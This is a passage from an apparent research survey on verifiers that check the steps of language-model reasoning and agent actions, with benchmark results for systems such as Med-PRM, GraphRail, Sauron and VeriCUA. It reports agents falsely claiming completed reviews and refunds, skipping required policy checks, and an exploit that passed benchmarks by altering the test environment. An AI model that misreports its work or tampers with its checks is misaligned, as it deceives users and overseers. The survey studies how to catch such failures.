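| 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.79, 0.49, 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | No |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.76, 0.49, 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.09 | Yes |

The paper presents the last set as an example of conflict that a simple average would hide, yet its own settings accept it.

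If λ is the same for every judge, the game's equilibrium only moves all scores towards their average by the same proportion. With λ = 1, disagreement shrinks to 40% of its original size, so limiting disagreement to 0.1 after the game is equivalent to limiting it to 0.25 before. The unequal λ values mainly give the visual judge more influence. Sinha and colleagues tested plain averages, but they report only how many steps each version accepted, not how many answers were right.

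The full method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all six benchmarks, by 2.4 to 6.0 points on five of them and by 22.2 points on CV-Bench-2D. Two trained critics also gained more than 18 points there, so the solver's low starting score on that benchmark may have had another cause. The method took 3.8 times as long as the solver alone. The main comparison doesn't include a majority vote over several solutions, which would be a simpler use of the extra time.

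The system can also run without rejecting any steps. It then subtracts the disagreement from each version's average score and chooses the version with the highest result. On about 50 questions, this got five more right than the standard settings did. Disagreement therefore seems more useful for ranking steps than for rejecting them, although the sample is very small.

The judges are copies of the model that writes the solution, so they are less independent than their separate roles suggest. If that model wrongly identifies a curve as a parabola, its visual judge is likely to make the same mistake. Unlike TIM-PRM's second model, the visual judge also reads the step before it looks at the image.

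### Training a verifier to look

Gui and colleagues' own verifier, RelPRM, uses no tools after training. To train it, they used a program to draw diagrams, such as shapes, charts and networks. Because the contents of each diagram were known, the program could also check whether each statement about it was true.

The program then edited the diagrams. Suppose a step reads "square E is to the left of square R." Moving R to the other side of E makes the step false, so the verifier should lower the step's score. Changing an unrelated shape should leave the score the same. Training also used versions of the images with distracting objects toned down. The verifier learned to give the same verdict with the full image as with the clearer one, but only when the clearer one had produced a better verdict.

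RelPRM picked the right description in 82 of the 100 test pairs, compared with 64 for VisualPRM. RelPRM scored 66.2 on VisualProcessBench, although the program-made diagrams look different from most of the benchmark's images. Training on the labels alone gave a score of 63.2, so most of the gain came from the edited and simplified images.

RelPRM's lead over TIM-PRM shows that a verifier can check images fairly well without calling a tool, although RelPRM still chose the wrong description, or scored the two equally, in 18 of the 100 pairs. The lead doesn't show that tools are useless, because RelPRM learned from 576,000 solutions and TIM-PRM from about 13,000. A fair test would compare RelPRM with and without a tool.

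### When does looking again help?

Some verifiers can enlarge part of an image before they judge. *ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that can crop images and retrieve pages from a document. But most of the evidence on when a closer look helps comes from solvers.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, compared solvers that never zoom, always zoom, or decide for each question. The questions concern small details in high-resolution images:

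| Solver | V* benchmark | HRBench-4K, one object | HRBench-4K, several objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never zooms | 85.3% | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| Always zooms | 87.4% | 92.0% | 57.8% |
| Decides for each question | 90.1% | 92.5% | 61.3% |

Zooming helps with small objects but can hurt when the answer depends on how objects relate. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the question is where a person is relative to a car. The solver that always zooms enlarges only the car, so the crop no longer shows their positions relative to each other.

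*VisualNeedle* (2026) tested whether models use what a crop shows. On its questions about crowded images, GPT-5.4 answered 14.3% correctly without tools. When it requested crops but received random parts of the image, it answered 23.7% correctly, less than with the crops it requested. When the random crops never contained the relevant object, accuracy fell to 10.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern. Crops therefore help when they show the relevant object, but can lower accuracy when they don't.

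A model can also use a crop just to confirm an answer it has already produced. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) reports that the solver DeepEyes often predicts its answer first and zooms in afterwards. If a verifier did the same, the crop would be no better as a check than asking "Is this a parabola?"

*$R^2$* (2026) defines a crop as unnecessary if a careful reader could already have seen the relevant detail in the original image or an earlier crop. A crop can therefore be redundant even if it shows exactly the right region.

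A verifier could check whether a clearly drawn curve is a parabola by asking for its height at evenly spaced points and calculating the differences between successive heights. A closer view would not settle the question, because the answer depends on the whole curve. For a parabola, the differences must change by the same amount each time. Heights of 0, 1, 4 and 9 fit this rule, with differences of 1, 3 and 5, but heights of 0, 1, 8 and 27 do not, because their differences are 1, 7 and 19. A few points can refute the claim if the second model reads them accurately, but they cannot prove it.

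## How are factual claims in a step checked against documents?

A step can contain a factual claim that neither logic nor a calculator can confirm, such as a person's birthplace or the effect of a drug. To check the step against documents, a verifier splits it into separate claims and searches for a passage relevant to each one. It then decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The verifier must also check whether the step's conclusion follows from the claims.

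Each label describes how a claim relates to a particular passage, so a true claim can fail the check. In an example from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's article on the newspaper confirms this, but its article on Arbore doesn't mention it. If a solver made this claim and cited the article on Arbore, the citation wouldn't support the claim, even though it is true.

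The opposite can also happen. In an example from Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, a woman has an enlarged thyroid, retracted eyelids and double vision, and the solver has to explain her eye complaints. Simplified, its reasoning is:

| Part of the reasoning | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| She has retracted eyelids and double vision | Supported by the case description |
| An overactive thyroid can retract the eyelids by overstimulating the sympathetic nervous system | Supported by a medical article |
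| So this overstimulation explains her eye complaints | Does not follow |

Both claims are right, but the second explains only the eyelids. The same article links double vision to an eye disease that occurs only in patients with Graves' disease, an autoimmune disorder. A verifier that checked only these two claims would miss the error in the conclusion. It could catch the error by checking the conclusion as a third claim, but only because this article happens to discuss double vision.

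### Early methods for checking claims

Min and colleagues split biographies written by language models into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score of a text is:

FActScore = (number of facts that the source supports) / (number of facts in the text)

FActScore breaks a text into short statements that each contain one fact, then calculates the percentage that a source supports. It checks individual facts instead of whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. On biographies checked against Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. The score ignores omissions, so a biography that states only one fact gets 100% if that fact is supported.

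*HalluLens* (2025) describes SAFE, a later method that also splits an answer into individual facts but checks them with Google searches instead of a fixed source.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own draft without documents. In their example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The model turns this into the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers Chicago, and removes her from the list. In the stricter versions of the method, the model can't see its draft while it answers, so it can't copy the mistake. Open questions about an image work the same way.

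On 56 questions that asked for lists of people, 17% of the names in the original answers were correct. The share rose to 29% when the model checked its draft with the draft in view, and to 36% when it couldn't see the draft. Part of the improvement came from shorter lists, and the average number of correct names per answer fell from 0.59 to 0.38. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model that relies on its own knowledge when checking may confirm a wrong answer.

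### Checking medical reasoning with Med-PRM

Yun and colleagues' verifier reads medical documents before scoring the steps of a solution. The documents come from clinical guidelines, textbooks, a collection of medical articles called StatPearls and a collection on rare diseases. The system retrieves 100 documents from each, ranks them and keeps the best 32, then gives the verifier as many of those as fit in 3,072 tokens.

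The search query is the question plus a whole solution, so the system searches once per question rather than once per claim. A passage that would settle a minor claim in step 5 may therefore never reach the verifier. A wrong solution could also make the search return documents on the wrong disease.

Gemini 2.0 Flash created the training labels by marking each step of a solution 0 or 1, given the documents, the question and the correct answer. The labeling cost about $20. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these labels. This model receives the documents but not the correct answer.

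In the main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 solutions to each question, and each method chose an answer. The table shows average accuracy over seven medical benchmarks:

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.0% |
| Verifier trained on hard Monte Carlo labels | 67.5% |
| Verifier trained on soft Monte Carlo labels | 69.0% |
| Med-PRM | 72.4% |

Only Med-PRM did better than the vote. Retrieval explains only part of its lead, because a version trained on the judge's labels without documents already beat both Monte Carlo versions. Adding documents improved the results further.

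Using Med-PRM to weight the votes of Meerkat-8B, a solver trained for medicine, gave the highest score on MedQA, a set of questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The score was 80.35%, compared with 76.0% for an unweighted vote.

Documents help most when the verifier lacks a fact. One solution included the claim that a blocked urethra in a fetus can lead to too much amniotic fluid, but according to a retrieved document, it leads to too little. Med-PRM's score dropped sharply at that step, while a verifier without documents still scored the step fairly high.

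Yun and colleagues also compared the training labels with 180 step labels from medical experts. On hard questions, the correlation with the experts' labels was 0.71 for the training labels and at most 0.34 for Monte Carlo labels. But the judge had seen the correct answers, so this shows that the training labels were good but not that the trained verifier is equally good without an answer key.

Med-PRM did less well on a later test, *MedPRMBench*. It flagged 83.8% of the wrong steps but also many correct ones, and its PRMScore was 56.1, compared with 75.4 for GPT-5.4 with only a prompt. The benchmark's task consists of a question and a solution, so Med-PRM may not have had the documents it was trained to use.

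Some claims have to be checked against the patient's case description rather than medical literature. In one of the benchmark's examples, a solution includes a made-up blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis, a type of tumour. An article about the tumour can't show what this patient's test found. Similarly, claims about what an agent did have to be checked against the record of its actions.

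### Judging searches as well as claims

When a solver searches for its own evidence, a step can also go wrong because the search was poor. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) trains a verifier to judge both the logic of each step and its support in the retrieved documents. In one of the paper's examples, the question is about Vernon Sewell, but another system's solver answers with sourced facts about John Sewell.

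The team collected 31,728 solutions to 2,000 questions that require several facts. QwQ-32B, which saw the correct answers, labelled each of the 109,664 steps good or bad under these rules, among others:

- A search is good if it is specific and finds relevant documents, or if it tries a new approach after a failure.
- A claim that isn't in the documents counts as invented, even if the judge knows that it is true.
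- A step that adds no information is bad.
- An answer is bad if it needs an unsupported leap or comes without a successful search.

These rules cover progress as well as correctness, so a step that accurately restates the question counts as "bad". The team kept the steps that follow an error because a solver can recover by searching again.

An 8-billion-parameter verifier learned to write a reason and then a label. In the team's test, a solver wrote 128 solutions to each of 500 questions per benchmark. The scores below measure how many words the chosen answers shared with the reference answers:

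| Benchmark | Majority vote | Vote weighted by VersaPRM | Vote weighted by PRO-Step's verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 49.2 | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| HotpotQA | 54.6 | 53.9 | 59.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 43.9 | 43.4 | 46.5 |

VersaPRM, a general-purpose verifier, judges logic without checking documents. When it or a mathematics verifier picked one solution directly, the results got worse as the number of candidates grew. Kim and colleagues think these verifiers gave high scores to invented but plausible solutions.

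They also used their verifier to train a solver. Of this solver's correct answers, 26.8% had a flawed earlier step, compared with 40.3% for a solver trained on final answers alone. QwQ-32B judged these flaws by the same rules that had produced the verifier's training labels, so the solver may partly have learned to write steps that QwQ-32B accepts.

The labels are least reliable for steps that contain only reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 499 steps by the same rules and agreed with QwQ-32B on 91% of the answers and 77% of the searches, but on only 56% of the 50 reasoning-only steps, barely more than expected by chance. Such steps make up just 0.5% of the training data, so they have little effect on the verifier's overall results. But the test gives little reason to trust the verifier's verdicts on their logic.

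### Comparing claims without a judge

Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, use language models only to extract claims. Their system, GraphRail, turns the question, the documents and the reasoning into *triples*, each made up of two things and the relation between them. A program then compares the triples using fixed rules.

Take the invented question "Where was the director of *Northern Light* born?" It yields two requirements: (*Northern Light*, directed by, unknown A) and (unknown A, born in, unknown B). Once the documents show that the director is Anna Lind, the system can reach six diagnoses on the second requirement:

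| Documents | Reasoning | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Lind was born in Oslo | Lind was born in Oslo | Grounded |
| Lind was born in Oslo | Lind was born in Stockholm | Conflict |
| Nothing on her birthplace | Lind was born in Oslo | Unsupported |
| Lind was born in Oslo | Nothing on her birthplace | Unused |
| Nothing on her birthplace | "I need to find where Lind was born" | Open |
| Nothing on her birthplace | Nothing on her birthplace | Missing |

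GraphRail compares two triples by scoring how similar their corresponding known parts are in meaning. The triples match only if the lowest score is at least 0.60. If the names score 0.95 but "born in" and "lived in" score 0.50, the triples don't match. The rules are easy to inspect, but a wrongly extracted triple still leads to a wrong diagnosis.

When GraphRail audits a finished run, it checks each claim only against documents that the solver had retrieved before making the claim. If the solver guesses "Oslo" and finds the evidence two searches later, the guess remains unsupported. The run counts as faulty if it contains an unsupported or conflicting claim, or if evidence for a requirement is still missing at the end.

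Jeon and colleagues first had people examine 500 runs of the solver Search-R1 on each of three benchmarks. Among the runs that reached the right answer, 19.6% on HotpotQA, 43.7% on MuSiQue and 55.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA still had an error in an intermediate step.

They then tested how well GraphRail found the faulty runs, measuring precision and recall over whole runs. The last column shows what a verifier would score by flagging every run, calculated from the team's count of runs with errors:

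| Benchmark | GraphRail (4B): precision, recall | GPT-4.1-mini: precision, recall | Flag every run: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 58.1%, 96.0% | 82.8%, 56.2% | 54.8%, 100% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 87.4%, 90.8% | 97.0%, 62.2% | 82.6%, 100% |
| MuSiQue | 94.3%, 98.5% | 98.0%, 61.2% | 93.8%, 100% |

GraphRail misses few faulty runs, but its precision is only slightly higher than it would be if it flagged every run. If the team's error counts match the labels used in this test, GraphRail flagged about 84% of the sound runs on HotpotQA, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged about 14%.

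The paper emphasises the F6 score, which gives recall 36 times the weight of precision. On F6, GraphRail scores higher than all the other verifiers tested, with 94.3 on HotpotQA, but flagging every run would score 97.8. GraphRail is therefore better suited to pointing a human reviewer to possible gaps than to deciding alone which runs to reject.

Its diagnoses can also guide a solver during a run, for example by prompting it to search again when evidence is missing. This feedback raised the share of questions that Search-R1 answered exactly right on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 38.8% to as much as 46.4%. It lowered the accuracy of ReAct, another type of solver, on two of the three benchmarks.

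### When the documents don't settle the claim

A failed search doesn't show that a claim is false. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which describes a way to assess agents, gives the instruction "Missing evidence creates uncertainty, not falsity." Its labels therefore include "unverified" as well as "supports" and "undermines". GraphRail also separates unsupported claims from conflicting ones, but either kind makes a run faulty. PRO-Step has only two labels and doesn't make this distinction. Two labels are reasonable for teaching a solver to stick to its sources, but a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true also needs the "unverified" label.

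If a source leaves out a claim, the omission is stronger evidence against the claim when the source would normally include it. Min and colleagues looked at 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven counted as errors because Wikipedia didn't mention them. One of these was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*; neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. An omission is fairly good evidence against a notable film role, but weak evidence against a donation.

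Negative verdicts also seem to depend more than positive ones on which source the verifier searches. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches. The number of supported facts per answer correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's count, but the correlation for unsupported facts was 0.82.

Sources can also disagree. *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that FActScore assumes they don't, but Min and colleagues found a contradiction within Wikipedia. A table lists one debut award for the director of the film *Kick*, while a sentence elsewhere credits him with several. GraphRail compares a requirement with only the best-matching triple from the documents, so it could accept either version and miss the other.

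An outdated source can reverse the labels. If a new edition of a guideline lowers a recommended dose and the verifier retrieves the old edition, the new dose appears contradicted and the old one supported. The verifier therefore needs each document's publication date and a record of whether a newer document has replaced it. The experiments with PRO-Step and GraphRail both used a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, which is adequate for their benchmarks but not for questions about current events.

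Finally, the solver and the verifier may rely on the same inaccurate page. PRO-Step and GraphRail judge claims against the documents that the solver retrieved, so a claim copied correctly from an inaccurate page counts as supported. A separate search helps only if it finds a source that didn't copy the same mistake. Tracing a claim to its origin can be more useful. For *Kick*, the inaccurate sentence cited a news article that didn't support it, so a verifier that opened the article could have found the error.

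## How are the steps of an acting agent checked?

When a step is an action, it changes something outside the text. An agent that issues a $40 refund has moved money, not just claimed that the customer is owed it. The verifier can then also look for evidence in the *state* (the files, accounts and settings after the run) and the *record* (the log of the agent's messages, its tool calls and the replies it received). But the agent may report work it never did, and some of its actions are irreversible.

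### False reports of success

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. A file counted as opened if the agent read even one line that appeared only in that file. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, it claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file.

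A program checked which files the agent had opened, so these figures rely on a language model only to judge what the agent claimed. The agent's fault is misreporting what it read, since reading selectively can be a sensible way to work.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found the same problem in simulated customer service. An agent might tell a customer it has processed a refund when the database has no record of one. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. Telecom is the only domain tested in which the simulated customer can also check the state. This may discourage false claims, but something else about telecom could explain the difference.

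Language models that only read the record were poor at catching these cases. Advani tried five models as judges with several prompts, and none reached an AUROC above 0.65, where guessing scores 0.50. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. Showing the judges the official task specification didn't help enough. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

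### State and record as evidence

Checking the state can reveal that a refund never happened, but not that the agent broke the rules to reach a correct result. Advani cites a study of customer-service runs in which 27% to 78% of those officially counted as successes contained a violation, such as skipping a required policy check. As in the solution that gets 15% of 80 right through two errors, the result is correct but the steps are not, so the violation can be found only by checking the record.

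When both kinds of evidence bear on a question, the state is usually harder to fake than the record, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a checking program for each task before an agent attempts it. If comparing the state before and after the run can settle a requirement, the program must use that comparison. It uses the record only for what the state can't show. If no available evidence can settle a requirement, the program marks it as unchecked.

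The record also contains the tools' replies, which are stronger evidence than the agent's messages because they come from the tools rather than the agent. If a bank's system returned a balance of $250 and the agent reported $200, comparing the two shows the mistake.

Checking the state can also give a wrong result if the agent can alter what the verifier inspects. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three benchmarks, because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify. *StateAct* (2026) describes a final check that partly guards against this. The checker receives the task and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages or plan. It must find the file or account that the task names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a separate file the agent created.

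### Checking before or after the action

A verifier can check a whole plan before the agent starts, each action just before it runs, or the record afterwards, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). Checking the record gives the verifier the most evidence but can't prevent harm.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking actions before the agent takes them. If the verifier wrongly refuses a valid action, the agent can try again, but a harmful action may be permanent. The paper assumes an agent that makes mistakes but doesn't try to defeat the check.

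Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, trained a verifier to judge single actions in this way. It is given the conversation so far, the tools and the rules, but nothing that happens later. It checks for invented information, broken rules and wrong uses of tools. If it rejects an action, the agent receives the reason and can revise. The table shows how different verifiers affected one agent, Qwen3-32B. The first column of figures is calculated from the team's published shares of right and wrong verdicts.

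| Verifier | Valid actions rejected | Average success rate | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt | 66% | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Trained, 4 billion parameters | 18% | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 15% | 30.4% | 19.5% |

As a verifier, GPT-4.1 rejected about two-thirds of the valid actions, and the agent did worse than with no verifier, although a single wrong rejection may be harmless. The trained verifiers made the agent more consistent but did not raise its average success rate.

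### Sauron: no verdict without verified claims

Most systems for checking agents run only after the agent has finished. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* introduced Scale AI's Sauron in October 2026, which checks a finished run against criteria that people have written for the task.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that the report is updated. Behind that reply are 51 recorded events, and the task has 30 criteria, including these:

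| Criterion | Evidence needed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The stored savings goal is $20,000 | State | Met |
| The saved Amazon total matches the account data | State and record | Not met: the report has $1,147, and the account data gives $1,832.48 |
| The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | Record | Met: the lookup came first |

Sauron works in four stages:

1. **Planning.** A small model groups criteria that probably share evidence. The Amazon and Chase criteria go together because both depend on data from the Chase account. The model also writes a short guide to the run, which can't serve as evidence.
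2. **Investigation.** For each group, an investigator model requests small parts of the state and record. It might search for an account lookup, for example, and then fetch the balance that the lookup returned.
3. **Checking claims.** The investigator submits each claim with a pointer to its source. A program compares exact values. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call, which sees only the claim and the cited passage.
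4. **Verdict.** The investigator proposes "met" or "not met", and Sauron accepts the verdict only if verified claims support it. It saves those claims so that a person can inspect them.

In the example, a claim that the agent had emailed the report failed at the third stage because Sauron couldn't retrieve the cited source.

To establish that the agent never called a certain tool, Sauron uses a program to go through every recorded call instead of relying on a search that finds nothing. For criteria that contain words such as "all" or "none", Sauron requires evidence that covers every case, and in large groups a separate model call checks that it does.

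The main test used 100 runs of a personal assistant built on Claude Opus 4.8, with 2,586 criteria that people had labelled. F1 here measures how well a verifier finds the unmet criteria. Process criteria concern what the agent did rather than the result. All the verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Verifier | Sees state | Sees record | F1, all criteria | F1, process criteria | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
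| Sauron | Yes | Yes | 0.96 | 0.97 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.92 | 0.90 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Yes | No | 0.92 | 0.88 | $2,058 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.52 | 0.82 | $235 |
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.65 | 0.77 | $76 |

Sauron cost about $3 per run. It disagreed with the final human labels on 65 criteria, or 2.5%, whereas the two annotators had initially disagreed with each other on 5%. In 48 of the 65 cases, Sauron had applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators, so a better verifier could score only slightly higher on this test.

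The best rival, Gandalf, didn't have access to the record, so its lower score doesn't show that its method is worse. In a second test, Gandalf and Autorubric both had the full record. The team made 637 pairs of runs, each consisting of a clean version and a version with a planted fault, such as an action that appeared to succeed but never changed the state.

| Verifier | Planted faults caught | False alarms on clean runs | Cost per check |
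|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Autorubric with the record | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf with the record | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |

Sauron's lead was especially large when the record and the state conflicted. However, the faults came from the team's own templates, and an agent that had learned to deceive Sauron might leave subtler traces.

The team also removed parts of Sauron to see what each contributed, using 860 criteria from both tests:

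| Change to Sauron | Change in F1 | Cost compared with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the record | −0.15 | 1.00 times |
| No separate check of claims | −0.03 | 0.60 times |
| One investigation per criterion, without grouping | −0.01 | 1.63 times |
| Whole record given to the investigator at once | +0.01 | 3.03 times |

Access to the record improves accuracy the most. Checking claims separately improves it less and accounts for 40% of the cost. Grouping the criteria and requesting small parts of the record mainly save money.

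### VeriHarness: testing both disagreement and agreement

Sauron requires a list of criteria, which most everyday tasks don't have. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its questions from the agent's own work. The agent attempts a task ten times, and the same model then acts as verifier, without a reference answer or grading criteria.

In a simplified example with three attempts, the task is to find a company's revenue for 2025 in its final financial report. Two attempts give 100 million dollars and cite a draft. The third gives 120 million dollars and cites the final report. The system then works as follows:

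1. The *disagreement resolver* examines points on which the attempts differ. It checks the version history, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and supports 120 million.
2. The *consensus challenger* examines points on which the attempts agree. It checks the source and finds that the amount is in euros, although all three attempts say dollars.
3. A new session of the same model reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and can revise it. The corrected answer is 120 million euros.

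A majority vote would have chosen the wrong amount, and no choice among the three attempts could have corrected the currency.

Such shared errors are common. The team examined ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of 434 tasks in banking, law and consulting. All ten attempts agreed on 917 points, but the agreed answer was wrong on 34% of them. The attempts disagreed on another 775 points. At least one attempt was right on 74% of these, but the most common answer was right on only 47%.

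The main experiments covered five benchmarks of long office and coding tasks. The scores below are averages over all five, each on its own scale:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Reading with Kwok and colleagues' fine-grained scores | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Tools with one general instruction | 49.4 | 51.6 |
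| VeriHarness, selecting only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Perfect selection | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Tools with one general instruction, then revision | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness without its skills, with revision | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| VeriHarness with revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |

With Gemini 3.5 Flash, a verifier that could open files and run code did no better than one that only read the attempts. Access to evidence helped little until the verifier also had a method for using it. Even then, selecting attempts with VeriHarness achieved less than a third of the gain possible with perfect selection.

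Most of VeriHarness's advantage over the simpler verifier, which has tools and a general instruction, seems to come from knowing what to check. In the last three rows, VeriHarness without skills scores only 0.6 or 0.7 points above that verifier, and adding the skills gives another 2.1 or 2.3 points. A *skill* is a short text, sometimes with a script, that describes how a certain kind of document tends to go wrong and how to check it. For example, one skill explains how to compare the formulas in a spreadsheet with the stored values. The team reports no test of the simpler verifier with the same skills. Such a test would show whether the separate investigators are needed.

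People wrote the 18 skills used in these experiments, but the verifier can also learn its own. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 read about failures on development tasks, including the grader's comments, and proposed new skill libraries. The best of these replaced the current library if it scored at least as well on those tasks. On separate test tasks from two benchmarks, skills learned from scratch raised the scores by 11.0 and 5.7 points and did better than the human-written skills. Starting from the human-written skills and improving them worked best.

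The learned skills are often more specific than the human-written ones. For example, one is to read the period in the label of a growth rate and check that the formula uses the matching columns. Learning these skills requires graded tasks of a similar kind, so the results don't show that the verifier could learn an unfamiliar kind of task on its own.

The consensus challenger never rejected a claim that all ten attempts got right, but it missed many errors that the attempts shared. In about 70% of these misses, it had checked a correct earlier result, and the error was in a later step. Suppose every attempt computes total sales correctly and then divides by the wrong number of months. A challenger that recalculates the total will confirm it and may stop there. The skills learned on both benchmarks came to include a warning that a recalculation matching the attempts doesn't confirm the answer.

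Selecting an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8, and revising it cost about three times as much. These figures exclude the cost of producing the attempts. The team spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so producing ten attempts usually costs far more than choosing among them.

### VeriCUA: inspecting the computer, and abstaining

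*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that operate a phone or computer. After the agent finishes, the verifier explores the machine to learn which apps, folders and databases exist. It then turns the instruction into requirements and looks for evidence on the screen or in stored data.

In one case, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips. A judge that looked at the final screen accepted the run, as did a checking program that a model had written for the task. VeriCUA found all three clips in the phone's media storage and rejected the run.

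VeriCUA separates *attested* evidence, such as a saved file or a database entry, from *asserted* evidence, such as the agent's statement that it has finished. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look but can't show that a requirement is met. When VeriCUA can inspect the machine itself, each requirement gets one of three labels:

- **Met**, if at least one piece of attested evidence from stored data confirms it.
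- **Unmet**, if two separate checks refute it.
- **Unknown**, in all other cases.

The verifier judges the task a success if all essential requirements are met and a failure if any is unmet. Otherwise it *abstains*, giving no verdict. The table compares the verifier with model-written checking programs, using Gemini 3 Flash for both. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a verdict of failure.

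| Tasks and verifier | Overall accuracy | Failed runs accepted | Runs decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone, program | 82.4% | 16.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Android phone, VeriCUA | 90.5% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| Desktop computer, program | 75.9% | 25.9% | 100% | 75.9% |
| Desktop computer, VeriCUA | 79.5% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| Scientific software, program | 76.9% | 21.7% | 100% | 76.9% |
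| Scientific software, VeriCUA | 86.4% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

The agent completed only 23.7% of the tasks with scientific software, so a verifier that rejected every run would have scored 76.3% there, about the same as the checking programs did. VeriCUA's higher score is more meaningful. VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion across the three environments.

The official labels also contain errors. VeriCUA accepted 28 desktop runs labeled as failures, but the team estimates that the agent succeeded in about 18 of them.

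Access to stored data mainly helped VeriCUA reach a verdict. On the Android tasks, it decided 45% of the runs when it could use only the screen and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It accepted three failed runs in each case.

VeriCUA can also work from a recording when the machine is no longer available. It then uses a quick first judgement where it would otherwise abstain. On the 1,019 recordings of one benchmark, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time and a single call to the same model 87.0%, but on the 284 hardest recordings the figures were 70.4% and 57.0%. VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens per recording, so it makes most sense for difficult cases.

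A checker that abstains avoids giving verdicts without evidence, but someone still has to decide what to do with the undecided runs. The published rates imply that about half of the undecided runs on the desktop computer had succeeded, so discarding them all would lose many good runs, and accepting them all would let in nearly as many bad ones.

Sauron never abstains. If an investigation runs out of budget, it labels the remaining criteria "not met" and notes that evidence is missing. The note lets readers distinguish a proven failure from an unfinished check.

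### Which systems judge single steps?

Only CAST's verifier gives a verdict on every action:

| System | When it checks | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | Before each action | A single action |
| Sauron | After the run | Criteria, which can concern results or particular actions |
| VeriHarness | After ten runs | Claims in the finished work, in order to select or revise a whole run |
| VeriCUA | After the run | Requirements, which it combines into one verdict on the task |
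| Veritas | After the run | The whole task, using a program written beforehand |

A checker that judges only the task as a whole can miss a dangerous action that the agent later reversed, such as deleting a file and then restoring it from a backup.

Among the systems that check a run after it ends, Sauron comes closest to judging single steps, because its claims refer to particular events in the record. When the team tested it on TRAIL, it located 73% of the marked errors in research tasks on average, compared with 55% for the best rival. But it identified both the location and the type of error in only 44% of cases, and in coding tasks these figures fell to 43% and 10%. These rates don't count false alarms. The test cost $841, about twice as much as testing the other verifiers, because ruling out an error can require searching the entire record.

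## How are tool-using verifiers trained?

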